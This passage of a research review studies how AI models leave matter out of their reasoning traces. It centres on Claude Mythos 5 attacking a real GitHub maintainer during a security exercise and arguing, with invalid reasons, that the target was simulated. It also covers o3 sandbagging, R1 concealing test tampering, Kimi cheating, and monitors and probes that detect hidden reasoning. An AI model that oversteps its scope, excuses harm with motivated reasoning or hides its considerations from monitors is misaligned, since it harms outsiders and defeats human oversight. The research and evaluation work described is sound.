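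Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They say they would need detailed information about its training to test this.

### How often harm came up without a question

The researchers also read the reasoning in runs where a model attacked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of these runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, even though a single remark anywhere in the run was enough to count.

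When asked directly, most of the models consistently said that an attack would cause harm. The question itself introduces the subject, so that rate is too high to use as a baseline for unprompted reasoning. A more neutral prompt, such as "List anything you should consider before the next step", would give a fairer estimate. The models may also have considered harm before compaction, in reasoning that the summary didn't preserve.

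Raising the possibility of harm often did not change what the models did. In one run, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to tamper with, then decided that the setting was "presumably staged". In another, Opus 5 listed evidence for and against the maintainer being part of the exercise, investigated further, and concluded that the maintainer was simulated.

Summarized reasoning could also include a consideration that the model never wrote. When the researchers ran their replays with summarized reasoning, 15 to 45 percent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue with the task. One had also appeared in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. They used the full traces for their analysis of reasoning.

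### Errors that all favored the same conclusion

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, many answers contained bad arguments. The researchers listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid and had Opus 5 check each answer for them. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared.

The most common argument, which appeared in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, started from a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers. But many human programmers use such assistants. If real and staged projects are equally likely to contain the file, finding it shouldn't change the odds that the project is staged.

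Other arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise had to have a solution and that it had found no other way in, so the designers must control the maintainer. This assumed what it was trying to show, that the attack was part of the exercise. The model also treated the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise as evidence, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12 percent of answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, as it had in the package incident, although 2026 was the actual year.

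Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers found none for the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

This pattern is stronger evidence of a bias than a missing mention of harm would be. An omission has several possible explanations, and an evaluator needs a baseline to tell whether it is unusual. With a bad argument, a reader can compare what the model wrote with the evidence it had. The direction of the mistakes is also informative, because ignorance or carelessness alone would lead to some in each direction.

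Suppose the release agent misreads ten test results, and every mistake makes the release look safer. If a careless agent were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that all ten mistakes went the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent.

The 15 types of argument are not independent, since several are versions of the same circular argument and others concern the maintainer's use of AI tools. If they amounted to only five independent errors, each equally likely to point either way, the chance that all five would point the same way would be about 6 percent.

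Two features of the study could also make the errors look more one-sided than they were. First, an answer that concludes the maintainer is simulated will naturally give reasons for that conclusion, good or bad. The other models provide a partial check on this, since they often said the maintainer was real and the researchers did not find clearly invalid arguments for that conclusion. Second, the researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice a weak argument for it. An evaluator could check this by having people grade the arguments without knowing whether the maintainer was real.

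Even if the bias is real and one-sided, it may not come from a wish to finish the task. Mythos 5 was taking part in an exercise, and a general habit of assuming that everything in an exercise is staged would produce the same errors. Järviniemi and colleagues favor motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task, but say the motive is hard to analyze. They point out that Mythos 5 argued worse than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its errors.

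The institute also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of its attack, using the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it finish the task, and its answers contained more invalid arguments. Yet the new evidence in these runs mostly pointed the other way, according to Opus 5, which assessed it without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6, and supported a link in 1.

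The model's answers moved in the opposite direction from the evidence, which a fixed habit of assuming it was in a simulation wouldn't explain. Its growing record of attacks is a better explanation. The model might have been defending its plan, or it might have taken its earlier actions as a sign that someone had permitted them.

A further experiment could test why the model's bad arguments favor a simulation by reversing which belief lets it continue. The evaluator could tell the model that it may test real accounts whose owners have agreed to take part, but must leave simulated ones alone. If the model reasons toward whatever lets it continue, its bad arguments should now favor the conclusion that the maintainer is real. If it simply assumes that exercises are staged, they should still favor a simulation.

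In a different check, the researchers told models to investigate the maintainer and report what they found. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often said the maintainer was real. But the simulator supplied the evidence for these investigations, so it isn't clear what a careful model should have concluded.

### Eight models in 100 simulated scenarios

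All of these replays start from one incident. To find out whether the behavior was more common, Järviniemi and colleagues had eight models attempt 100 different simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a stated target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far each model went toward attacking someone other than the target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its traces for not doing so |
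|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
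| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their traces suggest different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the task were easier. The researchers caution that many traces mixed several reasons and that their classification is only a rough guide. A model's stated reason also may not be what drove its decision, as the blackmail study found for statements about survival.

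Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which puts the upper bound on its attack rate at about 1 percent. But these were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, and if runs of the same scenario always turned out alike, the bound would be about 3 percent. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model wrote so much that 153 of its 200 runs reached its context limit before the exercise was over.

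Models mentioned harm more often here than in the replays. Among runs in which a model attacked, the share with reasoning about undesirable real-world consequences ranged from 40 percent for Mythos 5 to 99 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which also had the second-highest attack rate. GPT-6 Astra's case is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, but it suggests that a model can discuss harm in nearly every trace and still attack.

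The traces also show how models got past the objection. Some accepted side effects on people other than the target. Others read permission to attack into a routine user message asking them to continue, or argued that the task allowed or expected an attack.

### Anthropic's analysis of the same incident

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on October 23, 2026, the same day AISI published its own investigation. It covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

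The model's decision to attack was therefore not a rare outcome, unlike the internal research model's decision to stop. But Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21 percent of the original runs. The attack was apparently uncommon because few runs reached the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 usually went ahead with it. An evaluator could underestimate this danger by resampling only from the original prompt, and would overestimate how often it arises by resampling only from the late point.

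AISI's 25 attacks in 25 runs and Anthropic's 83 percent measure different things. AISI started from a summary of an attack already in progress and counted how often the model continued it, whereas Anthropic counted how often the model started one.

AISI and Anthropic largely agree about Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive model they tested. AISI also says its finding of one-sided reasoning matches Anthropic's conclusion about the package incident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings during the investigation. The evaluation group METR is to review the incident independently.

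XenoSpectrum and Järviniemi and colleagues disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum says the cause is either improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models more often recognized the exercises as alignment tests.

AISI's researchers suspect that training caused the bias by rewarding models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported it. This is in some tension with Anthropic's earlier search of the training records, which found that Mythos 5 rarely excused bad behavior by calling its setting simulated, and did so less as training went on. Those findings don't rule out the hypothesis, since a model could learn to favor convenient conclusions from tasks that involved no harm and no mention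 of a simulation. AISI acknowledges that its evidence on this point is indirect and that it lacks information about how the models were trained.

Anthropic stresses that the test ran without the safeguards that protect its generally released models. According to Kumari, Anthropic says those safeguards would have flagged the behavior. AISI is concerned about a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning and may accept the excuses in it, as happened when Anthropic ran the package transcript through its monitoring system. A safeguard that looks for attacks could catch one regardless of what the model believed about its target.

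In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic writes that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents" and reflect wider problems with the model's conduct in evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they tested only cybersecurity exercises, have no evidence about other situations, and may have missed behavior in their simulations that would occur in real environments. They also relied heavily on the models' traces and answers, which they had no clear way to verify, but they could not have analyzed the incident without the traces.

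## Tests in which the missing reasoning is known in advance

In both incident investigations, researchers had no way to check their tools' readings against what the model believed. To test whether a method can detect missing reasoning, researchers need traces for which they already know what, if anything, is missing. Some researchers delete steps from finished reasoning. Others introduce an influence and compare runs with and without it, or label a trace by comparing it with many others from the same prompt. More recently, researchers have trained models to leave out a particular consideration.

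### Deleting steps from a finished trace

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 math solutions in which human graders had approved every step. They deleted 10 to 70 percent of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked three language models from 2025 to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. At 70 percent, a typical 13-step solution lost about six steps, but the average rating was still around 3. The ratings also correlated only weakly, at 0.33 or less, with those GPT-4.1 gave when it could see which steps were missing.

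People have the same difficulty. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one picture with a moral question and a model's reasoning about it, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 39.4 percent of traces with an omission and 15.5 percent of intact ones. They reported errors much more often when the trace contained a contradiction (69.0 percent) or invented details (66.3 percent). The question's wording may have lowered the figure for omissions, since a reader could notice a skipped step without considering it an error. At the reported rates, if a quarter of the traces had an omission and the rest were intact, more than half of the reported errors would be false alarms.

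### Predicting the next step with a smaller model

A gap might be easier to detect from the text that follows it. If a model builds on a thought it left unwritten, a smaller model that is given only the written text should have trouble predicting the next step. *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model* (Ivanova, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved interview-style programming problems. In some runs, it also had to hide a backdoor that makes the program give a wrong answer on a secret input.

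The researchers made incomplete traces by removing random pieces of text or by having Claude cut the passages about the backdoor. A smaller model, QwQ-32B, then tried to predict each trace. One method measures its perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder to predict:

perplexity = [P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

If the predictor gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. In the other method, the predictor writes the next sentence, and Claude judges whether the prediction captures the point of the real one. A trace's score is the share of its sentences that the predictor got right.

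The sentence method distinguished randomly cut traces from intact ones almost perfectly. It also did well at distinguishing honest traces from ones where Claude had cut the backdoor, with an AUC of 0.925. The AUC is the chance that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity was barely better than guessing in this comparison.

As a baseline, the researchers prompted another small model, Qwen3-8B, to flag traces that had skipped any steps. It flagged 13 percent of intact honest traces, only 31 percent of honest traces with about a fifth of their text removed, and 52 percent of complete traces that openly discussed the backdoor. Apparently it often flagged reasoning for being strange rather than incomplete.

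The sentence method's score of 0.925 may not come entirely from the gaps either. The honest traces and the cut ones came from different prompts, and Ivanova, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have left some remarks about the backdoor in place. A useful control would be to have the model add a harmless extra feature and then cut the passages about it. The researchers also tested only one kind of programming task, and chose the thresholds that gave perfect separation after seeing the results.

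Deleting a sentence also leaves a gap that a model's own omission may not. Suppose the release agent writes, "The crash reports mention lost photos. That would be hard to undo." If an evaluator deletes the first sentence, the second no longer makes sense. An agent that never brought up the photos wouldn't have written the second sentence either, so its trace would read smoothly. A commenter on the predictor study raised a similar objection, that a scheming model could probably keep its reasoning looking logical. Some omissions are easy to notice, such as DeepSeek-R1's empty traces, but Claude's stated reasons for rejecting a job applicant looked complete.

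A predictor could still detect a smooth omission if the missing thought led to an unexpected decision. A rejection is hard to predict when the release agent has written only about successful tests. But if the agent leaves out users and approves the release, every sentence is easy to predict, so the method would probably miss the omission that matters most in this example.

### Nine tasks with labels from other runs

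Researchers can also leave a trace unedited and use other runs to establish the answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, created nine tasks, most of which work this way. They wanted harder tests because language models could already solve most monitoring benchmarks just by reading the trace, as their earlier *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* notes.

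They compared GPT-5.2 as a monitor against probes, which read activations, and a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only how often each word appears. They tested each method on familiar data, similar to its training examples, and on shifted data, usually from a different subject. The main score is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering yes scores zero.

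One task asks whether a model followed a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The researchers ran Qwen3-32B 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it. If the hint made the suggested answer much more common, they labeled the runs that gave this answer as following the hint. If it made almost no difference, they labeled the runs that gave the model's usual answer as independent. The hint was always correct, because with wrong hints a monitor could succeed just by checking the answer. These are some of the scores:

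| Method | Moral dilemmas (familiar) | Everyday physical problems (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe, which reads the whole trace | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The shifted data came from only 20 questions, so the probe's lead there is uncertain. The labels are also uncertain for individual traces. Suppose the model answers B in 40 percent of runs without the hint and 70 percent with it. All the runs that answer B with the hint get the same label, but about four in seven of them would have answered B anyway. The researchers adjusted the scores for this, but they still can't tell which runs the hint changed.

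In a similar task, the user stated an opinion about a moral dilemma before asking for the model's judgment. The best monitor and the best probe both scored above 0.8 on familiar data, but monitors and probes fell to about chance when the subject changed to sarcasm. The researchers measured how undecided the model was by interrupting its reasoning and forcing an answer. This measure alone identified the swayed traces about as well as the best methods, with an AUC of 0.83. A method that seems to detect the user's influence may therefore only be detecting indecision.

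Another task is to tell from a single trace whether its answer is common or rare for the model. When asked 200 times whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, for example, Qwen said yes 77 percent of the time. Most methods barely beat chance on shifted data, and word frequencies scored about 0.24 on both kinds of data. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues aren't sure the task is possible, because a trace and its activations may contain no information about how often the model would have answered differently. If so, only resampling could provide the answer.

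Monitors failed for a different reason when they had to predict whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning. The researchers resampled the reasoning 50 times from each chosen point. They labeled the point a stop if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 samples, and a continuation if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. Half of the test cases were stops, but GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in 93 to 100 percent of cases when its examples or thresholds came from other subjects, so it scored worse than chance. Probes achieved an AUC above 0.9 on the same cases, which shows that the stops were predictable.

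According to *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, human reviewers and monitors with optimized prompts often did no better than chance, and no method was best on every task. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. But these results don't show how often reading a trace fails in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for monitors. The probes and word-frequency classifiers were also trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled examples, whereas an evaluator who suspects that the release agent is leaving something out would usually have none.

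### Models trained to leave something out

A more faithful test needs an uncut trace that the model wrote itself, and a consideration that influences what the model does. It also needs a record, independent of the trace, of when that influence is present. To get these, researchers build "model organisms", models they train to have a property they want to study.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of a small model whose written reasoning was misleading in known ways. One version received the answer in its prompt and wrote reasoning to justify it. Another wrote about an unrelated problem, and a third wrote in code. The researchers then changed the trace and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. To test whether the model needed its trace at all, they removed it:

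necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

Here p is the probability of the answer with the trace and p₀ is the probability without it. If removing the trace lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is 0.91. If the probability doesn't change, necessity is zero. This measure identified the version that already had the answer. Substituting an irrelevant trace identified the version that wrote about another problem, and paraphrasing the trace identified the one that used a code.

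Most of these flaws are much easier to notice than an omission, since anyone can see that a trace is about the wrong problem. A necessity of zero would show that the release agent didn't need its reasoning to approve the release, but it wouldn't show what the reasoning left out.

Models that recognize tests without saying so are a closer match. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Extra type hints therefore suggest that the model has recognized a test, even if its trace doesn't mention one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled such a model's traces until they could detect no mention of testing. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points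 more often in tests, and a smaller model did so 65 points more often. These gaps show that recognizing the test still affected behavior across many runs, but not which runs it affected.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that labels each of its runs. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on traces from which another model had removed any discussion of evaluation or the sign. On exam questions from the MMLU collection, the finished model added the sign to 99.7 percent of its replies, but only 17 percent of its traces described the prompt as a test question. The sign almost disappeared when the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation.

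The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before the sign appeared. They used linear probes, a "Jacobian lens" that translates activations into likely words, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The median AUC across four datasets was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best lens and 0.63 for the best oracle. On one dataset, all three were close to chance (0.5). These figures may be too high, because the researchers used the same results to pick the best of many versions.

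One of the probes could be used to influence a behavior but not to detect it. On ordinary chats, shifting activations toward "evaluation" along the probe's direction raised the share of replies with the sign from 14.8 to 37.5 percent, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 0.9 percent. The same probe predicted the sign no better than chance on those chats.

The sign is also an imperfect label. The model tended to add it to prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test questions, but not to those where Qwen had suspected that someone was evaluating its behavior. The model may therefore be responding more to the format of an exam than to a belief about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues also point out that the sign itself expresses the recognition, so a model that never expresses it might be harder to study.

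Training can also cause unintended omissions. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) taught a model to write its math reasoning in the voices of different characters. Even without an instruction to conceal its hidden side tasks, the model then mentioned them less often, and a monitor's score fell from 0.94 to 0.68.

Donnelly and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, but their model could also help test methods that read text. An evaluator could run the small-predictor method on the model's traces and check whether the score differs between replies with and without the sign. Both sets should come from similar prompts, since exam questions may be easier to predict than ordinary chats. If the method could still separate the two sets, it would have detected an omission in unedited text.

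## Whether consistent absence indicates deliberate suppression

Researchers know why something is missing from a trace when they trained the model to leave it out, but they had to infer the reason in the hiring experiments, the studies of censored topics and the two incidents. Some of those omissions were consistent over hundreds of traces and convenient for the model or its developer. That does not prove they were deliberate, because a model that isn't suppressing anything can produce the same omissions, as the Bayes example with 20 release traces showed.

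### What would make an omission strategic

An omission is strategic if it meets three conditions:

1. The model can raise the matter, given the information it has.
2. The matter is relevant to the decision.
3. Whether the model raises it depends on what the model expects to follow from raising it.

For the release agent, the third condition means that with the same evidence e:

P(mentions users | e, a mention changes nothing) > P(mentions users | e, a mention stops the release)

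This doesn't require a written plan or anything like conscious intent. It does require the model to anticipate consequences in some form.

DeepSeek-R1 came close to meeting all three conditions in an experiment unrelated to censorship, although it omitted the information from its answer rather than its trace. While taking a math test, it found a note in which an earlier instance of itself admitted making the questions too easy, to prevent anyone from properly assessing the models for use in autonomous weapons. Asked afterward whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 said no in about 47 percent of runs. When the note said that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 said no in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently interpreted the question as covering the note. The consequences of disclosure don't fully explain the denials, however. When a whistleblowing developer had done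 the tampering instead, R1 said no in only about 7 percent of runs. In its traces, R1 also often argued that it should stay consistent with its earlier self.

An omission that comes from training can also be strategic, if it now depends on what the agent expects a mention to cause. If a developer penalized traces that sent releases to a reviewer, the agent might learn never to mention users. Or it might learn to predict when mentioning them would bring in the reviewer, and leave them out only then.

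Habit and limited attention can cause omissions whether or not a reviewer reads the trace. The agent might write about build times because most of the release notes it learned from do, or it might lose track of crash reports it read 50 steps earlier. Motivated reasoning is harder to distinguish from strategic suppression because both serve the model's task. But strategic suppression avoids words that could get the agent stopped, so only motivated reasoning should continue in a trace that nobody will read.

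### Deceiving by omission and avoiding knowledge

In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count as deception some cases in which one person lets another acquire or keep a false belief. As the title suggests, intent separates these cases from merely failing to inform someone. By this standard, the release agent deceives its operators only if it leaves users out of its trace in order to keep the operators believing that the release is safe. Without that aim, the omission can still mislead operators who read the trace, but it isn't deception.

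People can also keep the truth from themselves. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship full of emigrants. He talks himself out of them, sincerely comes to believe the ship is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Likewise, showing that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation would not show that its reasoning was sound.

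American law sets a stricter standard for willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court ruled that a willfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness requires only knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk.

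Mythos 5 fits the description of recklessness better. When asked, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent or less. It never tested the environment systematically, but that is different from taking steps to avoid finding out. Anthropic uses the words "recklessness" and "negligent". However, the model's low estimate may itself have been a product of its bias, which weakens the comparison.

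### Whether the matter comes up elsewhere

If a model raises a consideration in a comparable context, it doesn't lack the knowledge or ability to raise it. R1 could translate articles on subjects it refused to discuss, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized evidence of the real internet. But habit, limited attention, training and motivated reasoning could all keep a thought out of one context and not another, so comparing contexts can't distinguish between these causes.

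An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different result in a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August 2026. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable during a security exercise. It tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it broke into an outsider's machine. It considered that a target might have nothing to do with the exercise in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages, and it didn't question whether it had permission in any of them. When Anthropic asked what the machines were, the model never answered that they most likely belonged to an unrelated party. It may simply never have seriously considered this. A drive to finish the task is also a less convincing explanation here than it was for Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly tried to quit.

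Follow-up questions can also introduce the thought that was missing from a model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but said in 75 percent of its answers that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. This shows that the model could follow the objection once Anthropic raised it, but doesn't establish that the model had been avoiding the objection before then.

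Even a fresh copy of a model may judge the model's actions differently than the model itself would. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at a guessing game by reading the file that contained the secret number. It called this legitimate in 80 percent of answers when the researchers asked about its own conduct, but in none when they showed it the same kind of transcript without presenting the conduct as its own.

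### Changing the audience or the stakes

Changing only the consequences of mentioning the missing topic tests the third condition directly. If the release agent writes about users when nobody can stop the release but leaves them out when someone can, neither inability nor a fixed habit explains the difference.

However, a new audience can change what is worth mentioning. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to potential investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main customer used the product to monitor and target a population. The model added a warning about this in 65 percent of runs. The rate was 88 percent when the email was for the board, 29 percent for a reporter and 11 percent for a landlord. The researchers concluded that the model was mainly warning people who could lose money by acting on incomplete information. An evaluator who compared only the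 board and the landlord might have thought the model was hiding the surveillance from the landlord. For the same reason, the release agent might write less about users if no reviewer needed to know about them, and this reduction could mask a strategic omission.

Evaluators have to vary the stakes carefully, as a dispute about OpenAI's o3 shows. In one test, o3 read that if it scored above 50 percent in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of the subject. It sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. One group of researchers suspected that o3 thought the user wanted it to fail. When they edited the materials to remove this confusion, without telling o3 to do its best, the deliberate errors disappeared.

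A researcher who had worked on an earlier version of the test replied with results from 200 runs per condition. o3 still underperformed on several prompts without the confusing sentence when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when a high score had other consequences. The first group agreed that this answered their objection. Their edits had removed the behavior, but that didn't show that confusion was its only cause.

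An evaluator could use the same design for the release agent, describing a reviewer's power to stop the release in several ways and also mentioning reviewers who have no such power. If the agent's reasoning has the same omission whenever the word "reviewer" appears, whether or not the reviewer can stop the release, the agent may have learned a response to the word itself.

### Forcing the matter in and checking the direction of errors

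If the release agent holds a release when a question about users is added to its reasoning, indifference to users can't explain why the agent hadn't considered them. The cause could still be habit, limited attention, training not to mention users, or strategic suppression, because any of these could keep out a thought that would have changed the decision.

An agent that would approve a release regardless of the danger can still benefit from leaving the danger out of its trace if mentioning it would bring in someone who would object. So Mythos 5 may have had a reason to omit the danger, even though it attacked the maintainer despite AISI's clarifications.

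One-sided errors count against carelessness and ignorance, as with Mythos 5's bad arguments about the maintainer. An evaluator can look for the same pattern in omissions. Suppose experts list ten reasons to approve a release and ten to hold it. Ten of the 20 never appear in the agent's traces, and eight of those are reasons to hold. If the direction of a reason had no effect on whether the agent left it out, the chance of at least eight would be:

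[C(10,8) × C(10,2) + C(10,9) × C(10,1) + C(10,10) × C(10,0)] / C(20,10) = 2,126 / 184,756

The probability is about 1.2 percent, assuming that an unhindered agent would be equally likely to mention either kind of reason. Habit could make that assumption false, since release notes mostly explain why software is ready. One-sidedness is also weak evidence of motive, because R1's answers on censored subjects are extremely one-sided and training can account for that.

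### Evidence inside the model

If a researcher finds that a model's activations represent a consideration missing from its reasoning traces, the model probably didn't overlook it entirely. But in the hiring experiments, for example, finding that a model represents an applicant's race doesn't show that it left race out deliberately.

Anthropic looked for evidence closer to deliberate suppression in its internal research model. With its tools, it found consistent signs of rationalization at one point in the trace, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere in the trace, it found no evidence that the model had deliberately withheld doubts. This negative result is weak, because similar tools often missed cases where Donnelly and colleagues' model recognized a test without saying so.

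Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That is reasonable for many purposes, but written reasoning and follow-up answers are only reliable if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which is in doubt when an evaluator suspects suppression. AISI also cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish why Mythos 5 acted as it did, according to The Indian Express.

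### The cases compared

| Case and missing matter | Raised in a comparable context? | Changes with audience or stakes? | Changes the action once forced in? | One-sided errors? | Internal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: doubts about the plan | Yes, in some continuations | Not run | Yes, in the model's own words | Not run | Not run |
| Hinted questions: the hint | Often for a professor, rarely for metadata | Not run | Not run | Not run | Some, from probes |
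| Hiring and loans: race, gender, religion | Yes, by another model | Not run | Not run | Yes, in decisions | Yes, for race and gender |
| DeepSeek-R1: censored topics | Yes, in translations | Not run | Yes, it usually answers | Yes | Yes, in distilled models |
| Mythos 5, package incident: a real internet | Yes, by fresh copies | Slightly, without a control | Only when stated as certain | Mostly | Weak |
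| Internal research model: a real internet | Yes, by fresh copies | Not run | Yes | Mostly | Weak |
| Opus 4.7: permission | Yes, after a leading question | Not run | Yes | Not run | Not run |
| Early Opus 4.6: unrelated targets | Almost never | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Mythos 5, AISI incident: harm to the maintainer | Yes, when asked | Not run | No | Yes | Not run |

The column on audience and stakes bears most directly on strategic suppression, but its only entry is that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm somewhat more readily in a private note. Most of the other results show that a model could have raised the matter, or that the matter was relevant. These results support the first two conditions for a strategic omission but do not settle the third.

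### Whether the cause should matter

Arcuschin and colleagues treat a model's trace as an output that people can monitor, not as a true record of what happened inside the model. On that view, a stable gap is a problem for oversight whatever its cause. In the Bayes example, the probability of strategic absence was only 17 percent after 20 blank traces. But under both explanations still plausible at that point, 99 percent of the agent's traces would contain nothing about harm to users, so a monitor relying on them would nearly always miss it.

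Waiting for proof of intent is also risky because an innocent explanation is nearly always available. The researcher who defended the o3 findings argued that someone can almost always find edits that make misbehavior disappear, and then attribute the misbehavior to confusion. He expects this to become a common way of excusing models.

Some protections work without anyone knowing whether a model left out a line of thought deliberately. Anthropic tested a classifier from its coding product that checks each proposed action before it runs. The classifier would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

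It is reasonable to treat a gap as a warning if it is stable, relevant and useful to someone, not necessarily the model. For example, R1's silence about Tiananmen serves the Chinese government and withholds information from readers, even if R1 has no aim of its own.

Calling a consistent absence "suppression" also suggests that the model is holding something back. Naseh and colleagues produced R1's pattern in a small model with just a few censored examples. An evaluator who thought that model had an aim would expect its silence to end when the consequences changed, and would also distrust its other statements. The evaluator would probably be wrong to do either.

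The remedies also differ. If training caused the omission, more training may remove it. Honesty training got a small Qwen model to state most of the censored facts. If the agent lost track of the crash reports, its operator can repeat them just before the decision. If pressure to finish distorts its reasoning, permission to quit may help, as it did for the internal research model. None of these would reliably fix a strategic omission. The operator would have to change the consequences of mentioning the omitted topic or stop relying on the trace. Rewarding the agent for mentioning users might only teach it to write "Users should be fine" every time.

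Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 partly supports this concern with causes, but it also suggests that developers can sometimes find a remedy before they can explain the fault. Anthropic trained one version on early forms of the tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. It trained another without those tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it despite its slightly lower alignment scores. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, but it still doesn't know the root cause of the biased reasoning. Its classifiers flagged mild forms in 3.4 percent of training episodes early on and 2.0 percent late in training, so training did not appear to reward the behavior consistently.

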